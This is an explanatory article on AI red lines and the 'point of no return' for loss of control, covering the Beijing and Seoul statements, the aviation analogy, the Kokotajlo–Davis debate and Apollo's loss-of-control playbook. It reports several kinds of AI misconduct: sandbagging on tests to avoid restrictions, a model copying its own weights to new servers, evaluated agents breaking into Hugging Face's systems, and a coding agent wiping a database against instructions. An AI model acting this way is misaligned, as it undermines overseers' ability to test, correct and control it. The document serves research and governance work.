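# The point of no return as a red line for advanced AI, and why action must begin at earlier warning signs

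## Background: loss of control, capability tests and red lines

In the study of AI risk, a point of no return is the last moment when a given set of actors could still act to keep the chance of catastrophe below a stated level. The harm may come much later. A red line is a limit on the capabilities, behavior or use of AI systems. Nobody may cross it, and any crossing requires a halt. The idea comes from arms control, and in 2024 AI scientists, companies and governments took it up for the most advanced AI systems.

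### Frontier AI and how developers test it

General-purpose AI is software that learns patterns from vast amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from writing code to summarizing research. During training, an algorithm improves the model's outputs by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside a large network, so its builders do not write the rules it follows. A finished model is essentially a file of these weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Many of these now work as agents, which plan and carry out actions on a computer with little human supervision.

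Training produces abilities that nobody specified, so developers have to test for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes the usual methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score. A dangerous capability evaluation tests for harmful skills in the same way, for example by checking whether a model has enough knowledge to help with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and tailor their attempts to the particular model, trying one wording after another to get past its safety rules.

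All of these can miss things. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, and its findings depend on who is in the team, how many rounds of attack it runs and what tools the model has. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Even a sound test has a narrow scope. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluations of this kind establish whether an ability exists, not how probable or severe the resulting harm would be.

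### The dangers for which people propose lines

Company safety policies cover weapons assistance more consistently than any other danger. The worry is that a model could supply the expertise that a would-be attacker lacks, especially for biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, though nobody had shown that they would. Researchers also do not know how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still holds attackers back.

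The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that by the end of 2025 criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. The same skill helps defenders, and the survey does not settle which side gains more.

Self-replication means that an AI system makes or maintains working copies of itself. To do so, it would have to obtain computing power, move its weights there and keep running when people try to shut it down. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested two models on such tasks. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were uneven. Models of that time could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud providers require. In at least one laboratory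 study, however, a model copied a set of weights that researchers had presented as its own to new servers. Those systems are now well behind the frontier, so the results provide a baseline but little evidence of what the best models can do today.

The danger of AI-run AI research is indirect. If AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, every other ability on this list may arrive sooner, leaving people less time to notice and respond. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft all name some form of AI-run AI research in their safety policies.

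Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very hard or impossible, though rival definitions exist. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would have to be present together:

- The system has abilities that could undermine human control, such as evading monitoring or carrying out long plans.
- It has a propensity to use them that way. This could come from a person's instructions, or from misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.
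- People have deployed it somewhere that gives it access and opportunity.

An AI system can be misaligned without anything like malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin, and the two behaviors looked the same during training.

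Experts disagree sharply about how likely a severe loss of control is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior first. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, judged that AI systems at that time lacked these abilities. But in the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief by a scientific panel that the General Assembly established. According to the announcement, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment were all present that summer in a real system, not just in a laboratory.

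People stopped that incident, and the panel does not predict a severe loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, finds that current and near-term models may have some of the relevant properties, but that stronger and more consistent evidence is still needed to establish this. The incident is good evidence that the conditions for a loss of control can occur together outside a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about whether any existing system could keep people from regaining control, which is what matters for a point of no return.

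Some proposed red lines concern other kinds of harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists seven domains in which participants at the Seventh Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI governance, judged red lines necessary. Besides weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, they include large-scale manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice. A country that let chatbots exploit children would have allowed a grave wrong, but it could still change its laws the following year. A harm can be intolerable without being irreversible, and either property can justify a red line.

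### Red lines, capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Writers on AI policy often use these terms loosely, and the differences matter for what follows a crossing.

One example of a red line is a rule that no AI system may be able to copy itself without human approval. If a developer finds that its model can do this, the developer must stop, because better monitoring or a more careful release would not satisfy the rule.

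A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system at which specified safeguards become mandatory. Developers may cross it if those safeguards are in place. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer tightens security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors it in real time. Rules of this form are called if-then commitments, and they make up much of what AI companies have published on severe risks.

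A risk threshold limits harm rather than ability, and states the limit as a probability and a severity. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This quantifies the severity but not the probability. A complete risk threshold would also set a maximum probability, such as one in a million per year (an illustrative figure).

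In principle, the risk threshold is the better tool because people want to limit harm, but nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to apply one with confidence. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits, while the safety policies of AI companies typically do not. Most rely on capabilities and on phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning a significant increase in what an attacker could achieve. Jackson and colleagues accept that the phrase describes a real concern but find it too vague to enforce consistently. Two honest evaluators could look at the same test result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

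### From arms control to AI

Jackson and colleagues trace AI red lines to arms control and international humanitarian law, particularly the bans on biological weapons (1972), chemical weapons (1993) and anti-personnel landmines (1997). These treaties rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable as a category, so states should prohibit them rather than merely manage them. A second model comes from the life sciences, which have rules for "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results an attacker could also use. These rules are arguably the closer parallel to AI because they govern knowledge and ability rather than a stock of weapons.

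Other precedents are less closely analogous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose first article commits the nuclear powers not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone else. But as the commentary acknowledges, the 1968 treaty is meant to contain weapons that already exist, while the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence from being created. The paper also cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for a rule about a new technology. States adopted that protocol in 1995, before such lasers were in general use by armies.

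An AI red line also depends on testing more than the older bans did. A state that builds a chemical weapon does so intentionally, and inspectors know which substances to look for. But an AI developer can train a model for ordinary commercial purposes and discover only afterwards, or never, that it has a forbidden ability.

People in the AI safety community were asking where the red lines should go before any official body did. *Where are the red lines for AI?*, a forum post from August 2022, discussed what a global law against "dangerous AI" would have to say. It listed seven properties that might matter, including the breadth of a system's abilities, its opacity and its awareness of its own place in the world, but left open whether any of them had a usable threshold. The list deliberately omitted internet access, on the grounds that a system that would be dangerous with outside access should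 count as dangerous without it, just as dynamite is dangerous even with no lit match beside it.

### The Beijing statement

The first prominent set of AI red lines came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and the West; the first was at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The organizers report in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day, and that the officials responded with enthusiasm.

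IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites the scientific and governmental cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. It proposes five red lines, a list that later meetings would extend.

| Red line | What it rules out | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Ability |
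| Power seeking | Actions by a system that unduly increase its own power and influence | Conduct |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Effect on others' abilities |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can, on its own, carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial loss or similar harm | Ability |
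| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines | Ability |

The last column matters because a limit on ability can stop a developer before any system has done anything wrong. The line on power seeking covers actions, so a system could have everything it needed to cross that line without having crossed it. The deception line protects the tests for all the others, since a system that could reliably mislead its testers would make every other line unenforceable.

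The statement also sets out how to enforce the lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain sizes or abilities, and countries would give market access only to other countries whose rules met a global standard. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross a line. The signatories wanted methods for testing the lines to exist before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them.

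Zeng, Guan and colleagues share the aim in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. They see red lines as an external safeguard that should hold even when a system's built-in values fail. They grant that the Beijing statement was a first step, but object that its five lines look somewhat ad hoc, with no theory to explain why it includes these five and not others. The criticism seems fair, because the statement never says what its lines have in common. Irreversibility could be one such feature, but the statement does not use it as a test.

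### The Seoul commitments

The idea reached companies and governments two months later, when 16 companies made voluntary pledges at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The text, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, commits each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models are to breaching them. Each company also pledges not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

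The next day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* names two AI abilities that they recognized as possible sources of severe risk. One is giving meaningful help to non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, for which the countries cited the existing weapons conventions. The other is evading human oversight, including through deception or self-replication. China took part in the summit but did not sign the countries' statement.

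The commitments that companies made in Seoul gained more official backing than the scientists' proposal in Beijing, but they were less demanding. The scientists had proposed the same red lines for everyone, while each company kept the right to set its own. Most of the companies' commitments also concern risks that they are allowed to take once safeguards are in place. Later campaigns, such as the Global Call for AI Red Lines, have again demanded common limits.

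Still, the pledge to monitor how close a model is to a breach implies that the approach to a line matters as well as the line itself. One commenter on the 2022 forum post had already argued that red lines need a wide margin of safety, because there are unknown dangers and some people will try to cross the lines anyway.

Acting on earlier warning signs matters most when a red line is drawn exactly where recovery ends. By the time a test shows that a system has crossed that line, a halt would come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

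## What a point of no return is

"Point of no return" began as a technical term in air navigation, where a crew can calculate the point with simple arithmetic. Most of the difficulties the idea raises for AI already appear in that calculation, where they are easier to see.

### The calculation that pilots make

SKYbrary's *Point of No Return (PNR)*, an entry in an online library of aviation safety, puts the point where an aircraft no longer has enough fuel to fly back to the airfield it left. It depends on the endurance E, which is how many hours the aircraft can safely stay in the air, on the speed over the ground on the way out, O, and on the speed over the ground on the way home, H. An aircraft that flies out for t hours covers a distance of O × t and then needs O × t / H hours to get back. At the point of no return the two legs together use up the whole endurance, so t + O × t / H = E.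 Solving for t gives

t = E × H / (O + H)

Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 10 hours, flies out at 500 knots with a tailwind, and would return at 400 knots against the wind. The formula puts the point of no return at 10 × 400 / 900, or 4.44 hours, about 2,220 nautical miles from home. A crew that turned around then would land with empty tanks, so planners deduct a reserve first. Holding back one hour of fuel moves the point to 9 × 400 / 900, or 4.0 hours. The definition in ANAC's *point of no return*, a dictionary entry on the website of Brazil's aviation authority, includes the safety margin. The point pilots calculate is therefore usually a little before the physical limit.

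The reserve protects against only some mistakes. Suppose the crew turns back at 4.0 hours, 2,000 miles out, and meets a headwind that cuts its speed home to 300 knots. The return leg takes 6.67 hours, so the whole flight needs 10.67 hours of fuel, and the aircraft comes down 200 miles short. The reserve would have covered any return speed down to 333 knots. With the true speed and no reserve, the formula puts the point of no return at 3.75 hours. The crew, which had calculated it at 4.0 hours, passed it 15 minutes before turning back.

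One flight can have several points of no return. SKYbrary suggests that planners may want to assume an engine failure or a loss of cabin pressure after the turn, and each assumption gives a different point. The formula also covers only turning back. The aviation writer Barry Schiff argues in AOPA's *Point of no return* that the point has no practical meaning in civil aviation, because an airliner that reaches it is usually much closer to its destination and can fly on.

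Schiff, who has advised filmmakers on aviation for more than 40 years, had in mind *The High and the Mighty*, a 1954 disaster film whose navigator dramatically announces the point. The pilot James Albright, who also makes fun of the film, prefers the name "point of safe return" and finds the calculation most useful on flights to remote islands, where there is nowhere else to land.

*Past the Point of Safe Return* (Lacagnina, 2015) describes a flight to Antarctica that passed a point of no return on 7 October 2013. A Royal New Zealand Air Force Boeing 757 was carrying 117 passengers from Christchurch to Pegasus Field. Beyond that point, it could not get back to Christchurch or reach any other Antarctic runway that could take a 757. Forecasters assured the crew that the weather would improve, and the crew flew on. About 20 minutes later, the first reports of worsening conditions arrived. The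 pilots abandoned one approach in fog, circled for nearly two hours, and abandoned a second. On the third, they descended below the permitted minimum height, saw the runway from about 110 feet and landed safely. Investigators concluded that the reported weather had met the criteria for continuing.

### Kokotajlo's argument about AI takeover

In AI, the question came up in career planning. If very advanced AI is close, a plan that takes many years to produce results may produce them too late, so people making such plans wanted to know how long they had. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters for planning is the day when people who work on AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. The planners had been watching instead for a takeover in the obvious sense, with AI systems in firm political control of the world, giving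 people orders and monopolizing violence. Kokotajlo thought people might lose the ability to reduce the risk years before the usual milestones, such as the deployment of superhuman AI or a doubling of world output within four years. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made much the same point about existential risks in general, that people should focus on the time when they can still do something.

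One of Kokotajlo's scenarios begins with a superhuman AI agent that its developer still keeps isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. They will release theirs, and only another misaligned AI could oppose it. Conquest might take years, but Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late to prevent it. His definition works well here, but the scenario assumes that nobody can force the other developers to stop once persuasion has failed. A government that could close their data centers would still have a way to intervene.

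Another scenario involves no superhuman AI. Weak, narrow systems have spread through the economy, and their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They earn so much money that any attempt to slow down meets overwhelming political opposition. People still have the technical means to switch these systems off, but they have lost the political ability to slow down, which an accident or an election might restore.

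In the remaining scenario, AI has become good at persuasion and little else, and public debate has grown so tribal that neither AI projects nor governments will take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community of people working on AI risk falls apart or gets worse at finding the truth. This variant shows a weakness in the definition. If the point of no return comes when "we AI risk reducers" lose influence, the collapse of one small community would count as a point of no return even if several governments could still prevent the catastrophe.

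The words "significantly reduce" also cause problems. If researchers made AI so safe that only a tiny risk remained, nobody could reduce the risk significantly, but nothing would have gone wrong. If the risk stood at 90% and an all-out effort could bring it down to 60%, Kokotajlo's point would still lie ahead because people would have a great deal of influence, even though they could no longer make the risk small. A definition with a fixed level of risk handles both cases better. It also makes clear that passing the point is no reason to give up, since 60% is much better than 90%.

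Two months later, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo described the point of no return as the day "we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". It might be the day an unaligned system finishes training or the day its developer deploys it. It could also come years earlier, if less advanced systems cause things to go badly wrong. He added that it would probably not be a single day.

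### Davis's falling ball

Kokotajlo's post *The date of AI Takeover* drew a long argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In the comments, Zack Davis accepted that people have to act before an outcome occurs, but he argued that the point of no return is a feature of somebody's plan rather than of the world. He wrote that the concept "only makes sense relative to a class of interventions".

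Davis's example is a 1 kg ball falling from rest. Gravity adds 9.8 meters per second to its speed every second, so if air resistance is negligible, its momentum after t seconds is 9.8t kg·m/s. When it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is used to stop it. A net that can absorb 49 kg·m/s is strong enough for the first 5 seconds, and one that can absorb 98 kg·m/s is strong enough for the first 10. Davis concluded that nobody can find the point of no return before deciding how strong a net to use, because the net's strength determines where the point is.

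People can move the point of no return for AI. Chips that a regulator could switch off remotely would push it later, as would a treaty under which governments could halt a training run within days. Anyone who forecasts a date for the point of no return and treats it as fixed will overlook the value of such measures.

Kokotajlo agreed with almost all of this but denied making the mistake. His post had defined the point relative to a "we", a group with some influence that it could lose, and he thought most readers already understood this. Davis replied that the problem was not just the wording. He argued that influence over real events is so tangled that there is probably no identifiable moment when it disappears. In his view, a pessimist about AI should think that most of the chance has already gone, some of it when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not abandon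 his other work in 1960 to focus on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Davis saw no reason why the loss of influence should have a particular date, even though a takeover would.

Kokotajlo had allowed for this in his original post, where he mentioned that control might slip away over several years and that the process might already have begun. Davis complained that he treated the possibility as an afterthought. Kokotajlo answered that he measures the loss from the influence people have now, so the point cannot already have passed. It comes when most of the remaining influence is gone. This avoids the absurdity about the Greeks, but a group that lost nine-tenths of its influence in the last five years and will lose nine-tenths of the rest in the next five could say at every stage that the point was still ahead. In September 2022 Kokotajlo published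 a post titled *Replacement for PONR concept*, which suggests that he too had come to want a better concept.

### A formal definition

Davis's objection rules out a point of no return that exists independently of anyone's options. It leaves room for one whose terms somebody has spelled out. Take a set of actors and the policies open to them at time t, where a policy is a whole plan, including how to respond to new information. Let p be the highest probability of catastrophe that they will accept. Then define

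R(t) = the lowest probability of catastrophe that any policy available at time t can achieve

The point of no return is the last time at which R(t) is at or below p before first rising above it. Until then, somebody in the set can still act to keep the risk acceptable, but afterwards nobody in the set can.

Whether a point of no return has passed depends on who the actors are. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer has passed its point of no return because it can no longer end the danger by deleting its own copy, but a government with police and access to data centers may not have, since it might still find the stolen one. The answer also depends on which policies count as "available". One participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that if every physically possible policy counts, there is hardly ever a point of no return, because somebody could always type in the source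 code of a safe superintelligence. The definition is useful only if it is limited to policies that the actors know how to carry out.

Probabilities also need a basis in evidence. The crew in the worked example above expected to make 400 knots on the way home and, by that estimate, turned back in time. Someone who knew about the headwind would have put the point of no return earlier. People can only decide what to do using the evidence they have, but the better-informed estimate is the one to use when judging afterwards whether they acted in time.

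Choosing p gives a date for the point of no return even when the loss is gradual, at least for practical purposes. If R(t) starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point a year, actors who accept 5% reach their point after three years and actors who accept 10% reach theirs after eight. Nothing dramatic happens in either year, and Davis is right that such a date marks no natural boundary, but neither does a speed limit, and drivers can still obey one. The choice of p matters less when R(t) rises quickly. If it jumps from 2% to 40% in a month, everyone who accepts a risk between those figures reaches their point within that month.

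Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, treats the same problem geometrically. Within the set of a system's acceptable states, the viability kernel contains those from which some course of action can keep the system acceptable indefinitely. A car approaching a cliff at 20 meters per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 meters per second every second, needs 40 meters to stop. If it is still moving at that speed 30 meters from the edge, it is undamaged and on solid ground, so its state is acceptable, but it has left the kernel because the brakes can no longer stop it in time. In these terms, a system passes the point of no return when it leaves the kernel, which can happen well before it leaves the acceptable set.

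Climate researchers have quantified the point of no return. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) starts from a set of desirable climate states and a set of control options, such as emissions cuts, and applies a version of viability theory that allows for chance. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) calculates the latest year in which governments could begin a given policy and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees in 2100. Each policy has its own date, so the point of no return depends heavily on which policy is assumed.

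| Growth in the share of renewable energy | Required chance of staying below 2 degrees | Large-scale removal of carbon dioxide | Latest year to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 67% | No | 2035 |
| 2% a year | 67% | Yes | 2042 |
| 5% a year | 67% | No | 2045 |
| 2% a year | 95% | No | 2022 |

With the same atmosphere and the same policy, accepting less risk brings the point of no return forward by 13 years, while a faster policy delays it by 10. But *The point of no return*, a figure the European Geosciences Union published from the same research, marks some outcomes as unachievable because even an instant end to all emissions would not secure them.

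Aengenheyster and colleagues found that their dates were robust to within a few years, because they could derive temperatures from a large set of climate simulations. Nobody has an equivalent model for AI, so nobody can calculate R(t) for a loss of control with similar confidence. For AI, the formal definition is mainly useful for identifying what people disagree about. Two experts who name different dates may disagree about the technology, or they may have different actors or levels of risk in mind.

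### Harm, discovery and tipping points

On the Antarctic flight, three moments that people easily confuse came at different times. Shortly before one o'clock, the aircraft lost the option of turning back. About 20 minutes later, the crew learned that it might need that option, and the dangerous part came hours afterwards, over the runway. In an AI catastrophe, people could likewise lose the chance to prevent the harm before they discover that they need it. That discovery could come at any time before the harm, or never.

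The flight ended without harm, although the crew could do nothing to make the risk small again once fog had closed in. Passing a point of no return therefore does not make harm certain, because chance can still bring R(t) back down, through a gap in the fog or, with AI, through a system that turns out to be harmless. The definition refers to the first time R(t) rises above p because otherwise every catastrophe averted by luck would count as one that people had been able to prevent all along.

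The flight also differs from the textbook case because the forecast was still good when the crew could no longer turn back, so the risk was still low on the evidence the crew had. On that evidence, the crew passed its point of no return, in the formal sense, only when the bad reports arrived. Running short of fuel had removed an option without yet raising the risk. AI developers can be in a similar position when they give up a safeguard they do not expect to need.

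A tipping point is a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks carry it into a different state, as when an ice sheet has shrunk so far that it keeps melting without further warming. It is a property of the system, while a point of no return also depends on what people can do about it, and either can come first. The climate date of 2035 reflects how slowly an economy changes its energy supply, and the world could pass it before the temperature reached 2 degrees. Conversely, AI systems that speed up their own development might start a feedback loop while their developers can still cut the power.

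### Hard and soft points of no return

Some writers on AI risk distinguish between a hard and a soft point of no return. At the hard point, AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent people from switching them off. At the soft point, people could still switch them off but no longer want to, because the systems have become too important to the economy, to armies or to their users' romantic lives. These writers think the soft point will quite likely come first and be about as hard to recover from.

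There has already been a small case of people refusing to give up an AI system. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying customers because so many people liked it. The episode is weak evidence for the view, held by some readers of the soft-point argument, that society has clearly passed the point already. OpenAI could have refused to restore the model, and fewer users might have defended a model that threatened their safety.

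The main objection is that political will comes and goes. Governments that don't want to restrain AI this year may want to next year, after mass unemployment, a change of leader or a frightening accident. If the will can come back, "point of no return" seems to be the wrong term. Defenders of the idea answer that they mean a world where AI interests have captured institutions so completely that no independent will to govern is left, rather than a passing lack of interest.

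The formal definition helps to settle this because R(t) already includes the chance that political will might return. Campaigners today could, for example, spend three years rebuilding public support and then press for a ban. If that plan would probably work in time, R(t) is still low and they have not passed the point, however bleak the politics look. If the plan would probably fail, or succeed only after AI systems had become able to resist, R(t) is high. In that case the soft point does count as a point of no return, even though public opinion might later recover.

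Whether a point of no return has been reached also depends on whose options are being considered. A campaigner has to treat governments' attitudes as part of the circumstances, but the governments themselves can choose to change them. A state that could switch off a dangerous system but prefers not to still has that option. If unwillingness counted as inability, every refusal to act would be a point of no return. The case is harder when each government would stop if the others did, but none will go first. No single state then has a policy that keeps the risk low, although all of them together do. For the group, this failure to agree becomes a point of no return only when there is too little time left to reach an agreement and carry it out.

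## What makes a loss unrecoverable

People use "unrecoverable" to describe both an ability that nobody can take back and a risk that nobody can reduce, but either can occur without the other.

If a developer discovers that its model can help design a pathogen, it can delete the weights while they are still only on its own servers, but after publishing them it can't delete the copies that others have downloaded. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model that it hosts itself, such as monitoring use, cutting off an abusive customer, updating the safeguards or withdrawing the model. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards, connect the model to other tools and pass it on, and the developer may never know. Publishing a training method is also irreversible, because nobody can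 make other laboratories forget it.

A level of risk is unrecoverable when no measure open to the actors can bring it back to the level they accept. Formally, R(t) has risen above p and will stay there. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a model's weights raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 8% if nobody responds, and that screening orders for synthetic DNA would cut it to 3%. The weights cannot be recalled, but actors who accept a 5% risk have not passed their point of no return. If the best available response cut the risk only to 6%, they would have passed it on the day of publication.

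A loss could be unrecoverable even when every AI system in a country has a working off switch, if hospitals and power stations would fail without those systems.

### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has tried to grade losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to stop. For its *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. The team plotted these on a graph with two axes:

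- Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly.
- Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt. This covers both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and stopping whatever it has already set off.

Persistence has two parts because stopping an AI system may not stop the harm it started. In an engineered pandemic, for example, switching off the system would not stop the virus. Persistence concerns whether the harm can be interrupted, not whether the damage can be repaired. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes midway, which leaves the fallen ones down.

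They then divide the graph into three degrees. Deviation covers events that are easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment. One example is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are in this category, including two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a large war. In one of the eight, an AI system locks administrators out of infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people pull the systems offline. The other four scenarios are strict losses of control, which are maximally severe and permanent, and all four end in human extinction.

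The graph is less informative about irreversibility than its axes suggest. Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes. The score on each is

100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

which gives 62 for the $1.4 billion threshold, 71 for the cheapest scenario at $30 billion, and 100 for extinction, which they price at $550 trillion. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal. The method cannot separate a terrible disaster that ends in a week from a moderate harm that lasts forever, and for a point of no return that is the distinction that matters. The team lists scenarios of this kind as a subject for further research.

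The playbook also leaves out permanent disempowerment. Its summary defines strict loss of control as ending in extinction. The main text gives extinction only as an example, but a footnote excludes disempowerment as too uncertain. If people survived but never again had a say in how the world is run, the loss of control would not be bounded, since nobody could end it, and it would not be strict under the summary's wording either. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, avoids this problem by asking only whether people can regain control. If they can't, the result may be extinction, but it may also be a dystopia or the complete marginalization of humanity, locked in indefinitely. This seems the better test for drawing a red line.

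### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues also describe a state of vulnerability that comes before any loss of control. Society is in this state when AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. People might create this state by putting AI systems in charge of critical infrastructure to keep up with competitors. AI systems might create it by exploiting security flaws to get resources they were never meant to have. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. The playbook compares this state to a bomb that has its wires and explosives in place and needs only to be ignited.

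The playbook argues that a society in this state should expect to lose control eventually, because avoiding it would require every system to run without a serious malfunction for its whole service life, and nobody could prove in advance that it would. This is a good reason to think that the danger accumulates, but it doesn't establish that a loss of control is likely within any particular period. If the chance of a triggering failure is q each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Over 50 years, that is about 40% if q is 1%, but only about 5% if q is 0.1%. Stix and colleagues deliberately give no estimates of likelihood.

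A state of vulnerability is not necessarily a point of no return, because people may still be able to withdraw the access they have given AI systems. Stix and colleagues also think that strong monitoring and control measures could, at least in theory, contain the danger for as long as necessary. The point of no return comes when people can no longer withdraw that access without unacceptable consequences and the remaining safeguards cannot keep the risk acceptable. This could happen without any noticeable event, which is partly why the playbook calls loss of control a "creeping problem".

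### Whether the way back is part of the definition

Official definitions differ on whether people have lost control if they can easily regain it. The definition in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), does not mention recovery. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants, includes recovery in its definition, as does the safety survey by Bengio and colleagues.

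| Definition | What it says about control | Must recovery be difficult? | Does it include gradually ceding control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No | Not mentioned |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Systems operate outside human control | Yes, there is "no clear path to regaining control" | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Yes, it is "extremely costly or impossible" | No, the chapter covers only systems that actively undermine control |

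On a loose reading, the EU wording would cover the agent that deleted the database, because its user could not reliably direct it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) counts even a chatbot that gets around one of its own safety rules as technically a loss of control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the Code meant anything so broad. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant effect on the EU market, and one deleted database is very unlikely to have that effect.

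The survey's 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which the Singapore document has kept. That phrase concerns what people know, so it would include a case with an easy remedy that nobody had found yet. The 2026 wording concerns how much people would have to sacrifice to regain control, so it includes a case with a known remedy that nobody wants to use, such as shutting down a continent's electricity supply.

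These differences affect where a red line can go. If a rule forbids losing control of an AI system, a developer under the EU wording could break it and regain control within the hour, and the halt that followed could still prevent something worse. Under the Singapore wording, a breach would already mean there was no clear way back. A regulator using that definition therefore has to draw the line earlier, at a step people can still refuse or undo, such as giving a poorly understood system control of a power grid.

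### How OpenAI uses "irremediable"

OpenAI considers irreversibility when it decides which AI capabilities to track under the Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria that a capability's risk must meet: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion covers sudden harms even if people could repair them, as well as slow harms that are beyond repair. The slow loss of human influence to AI systems might therefore meet it, but would have difficulty meeting the requirement that risks be measurable. These criteria determine what OpenAI tracks, so they are not themselves a red line.

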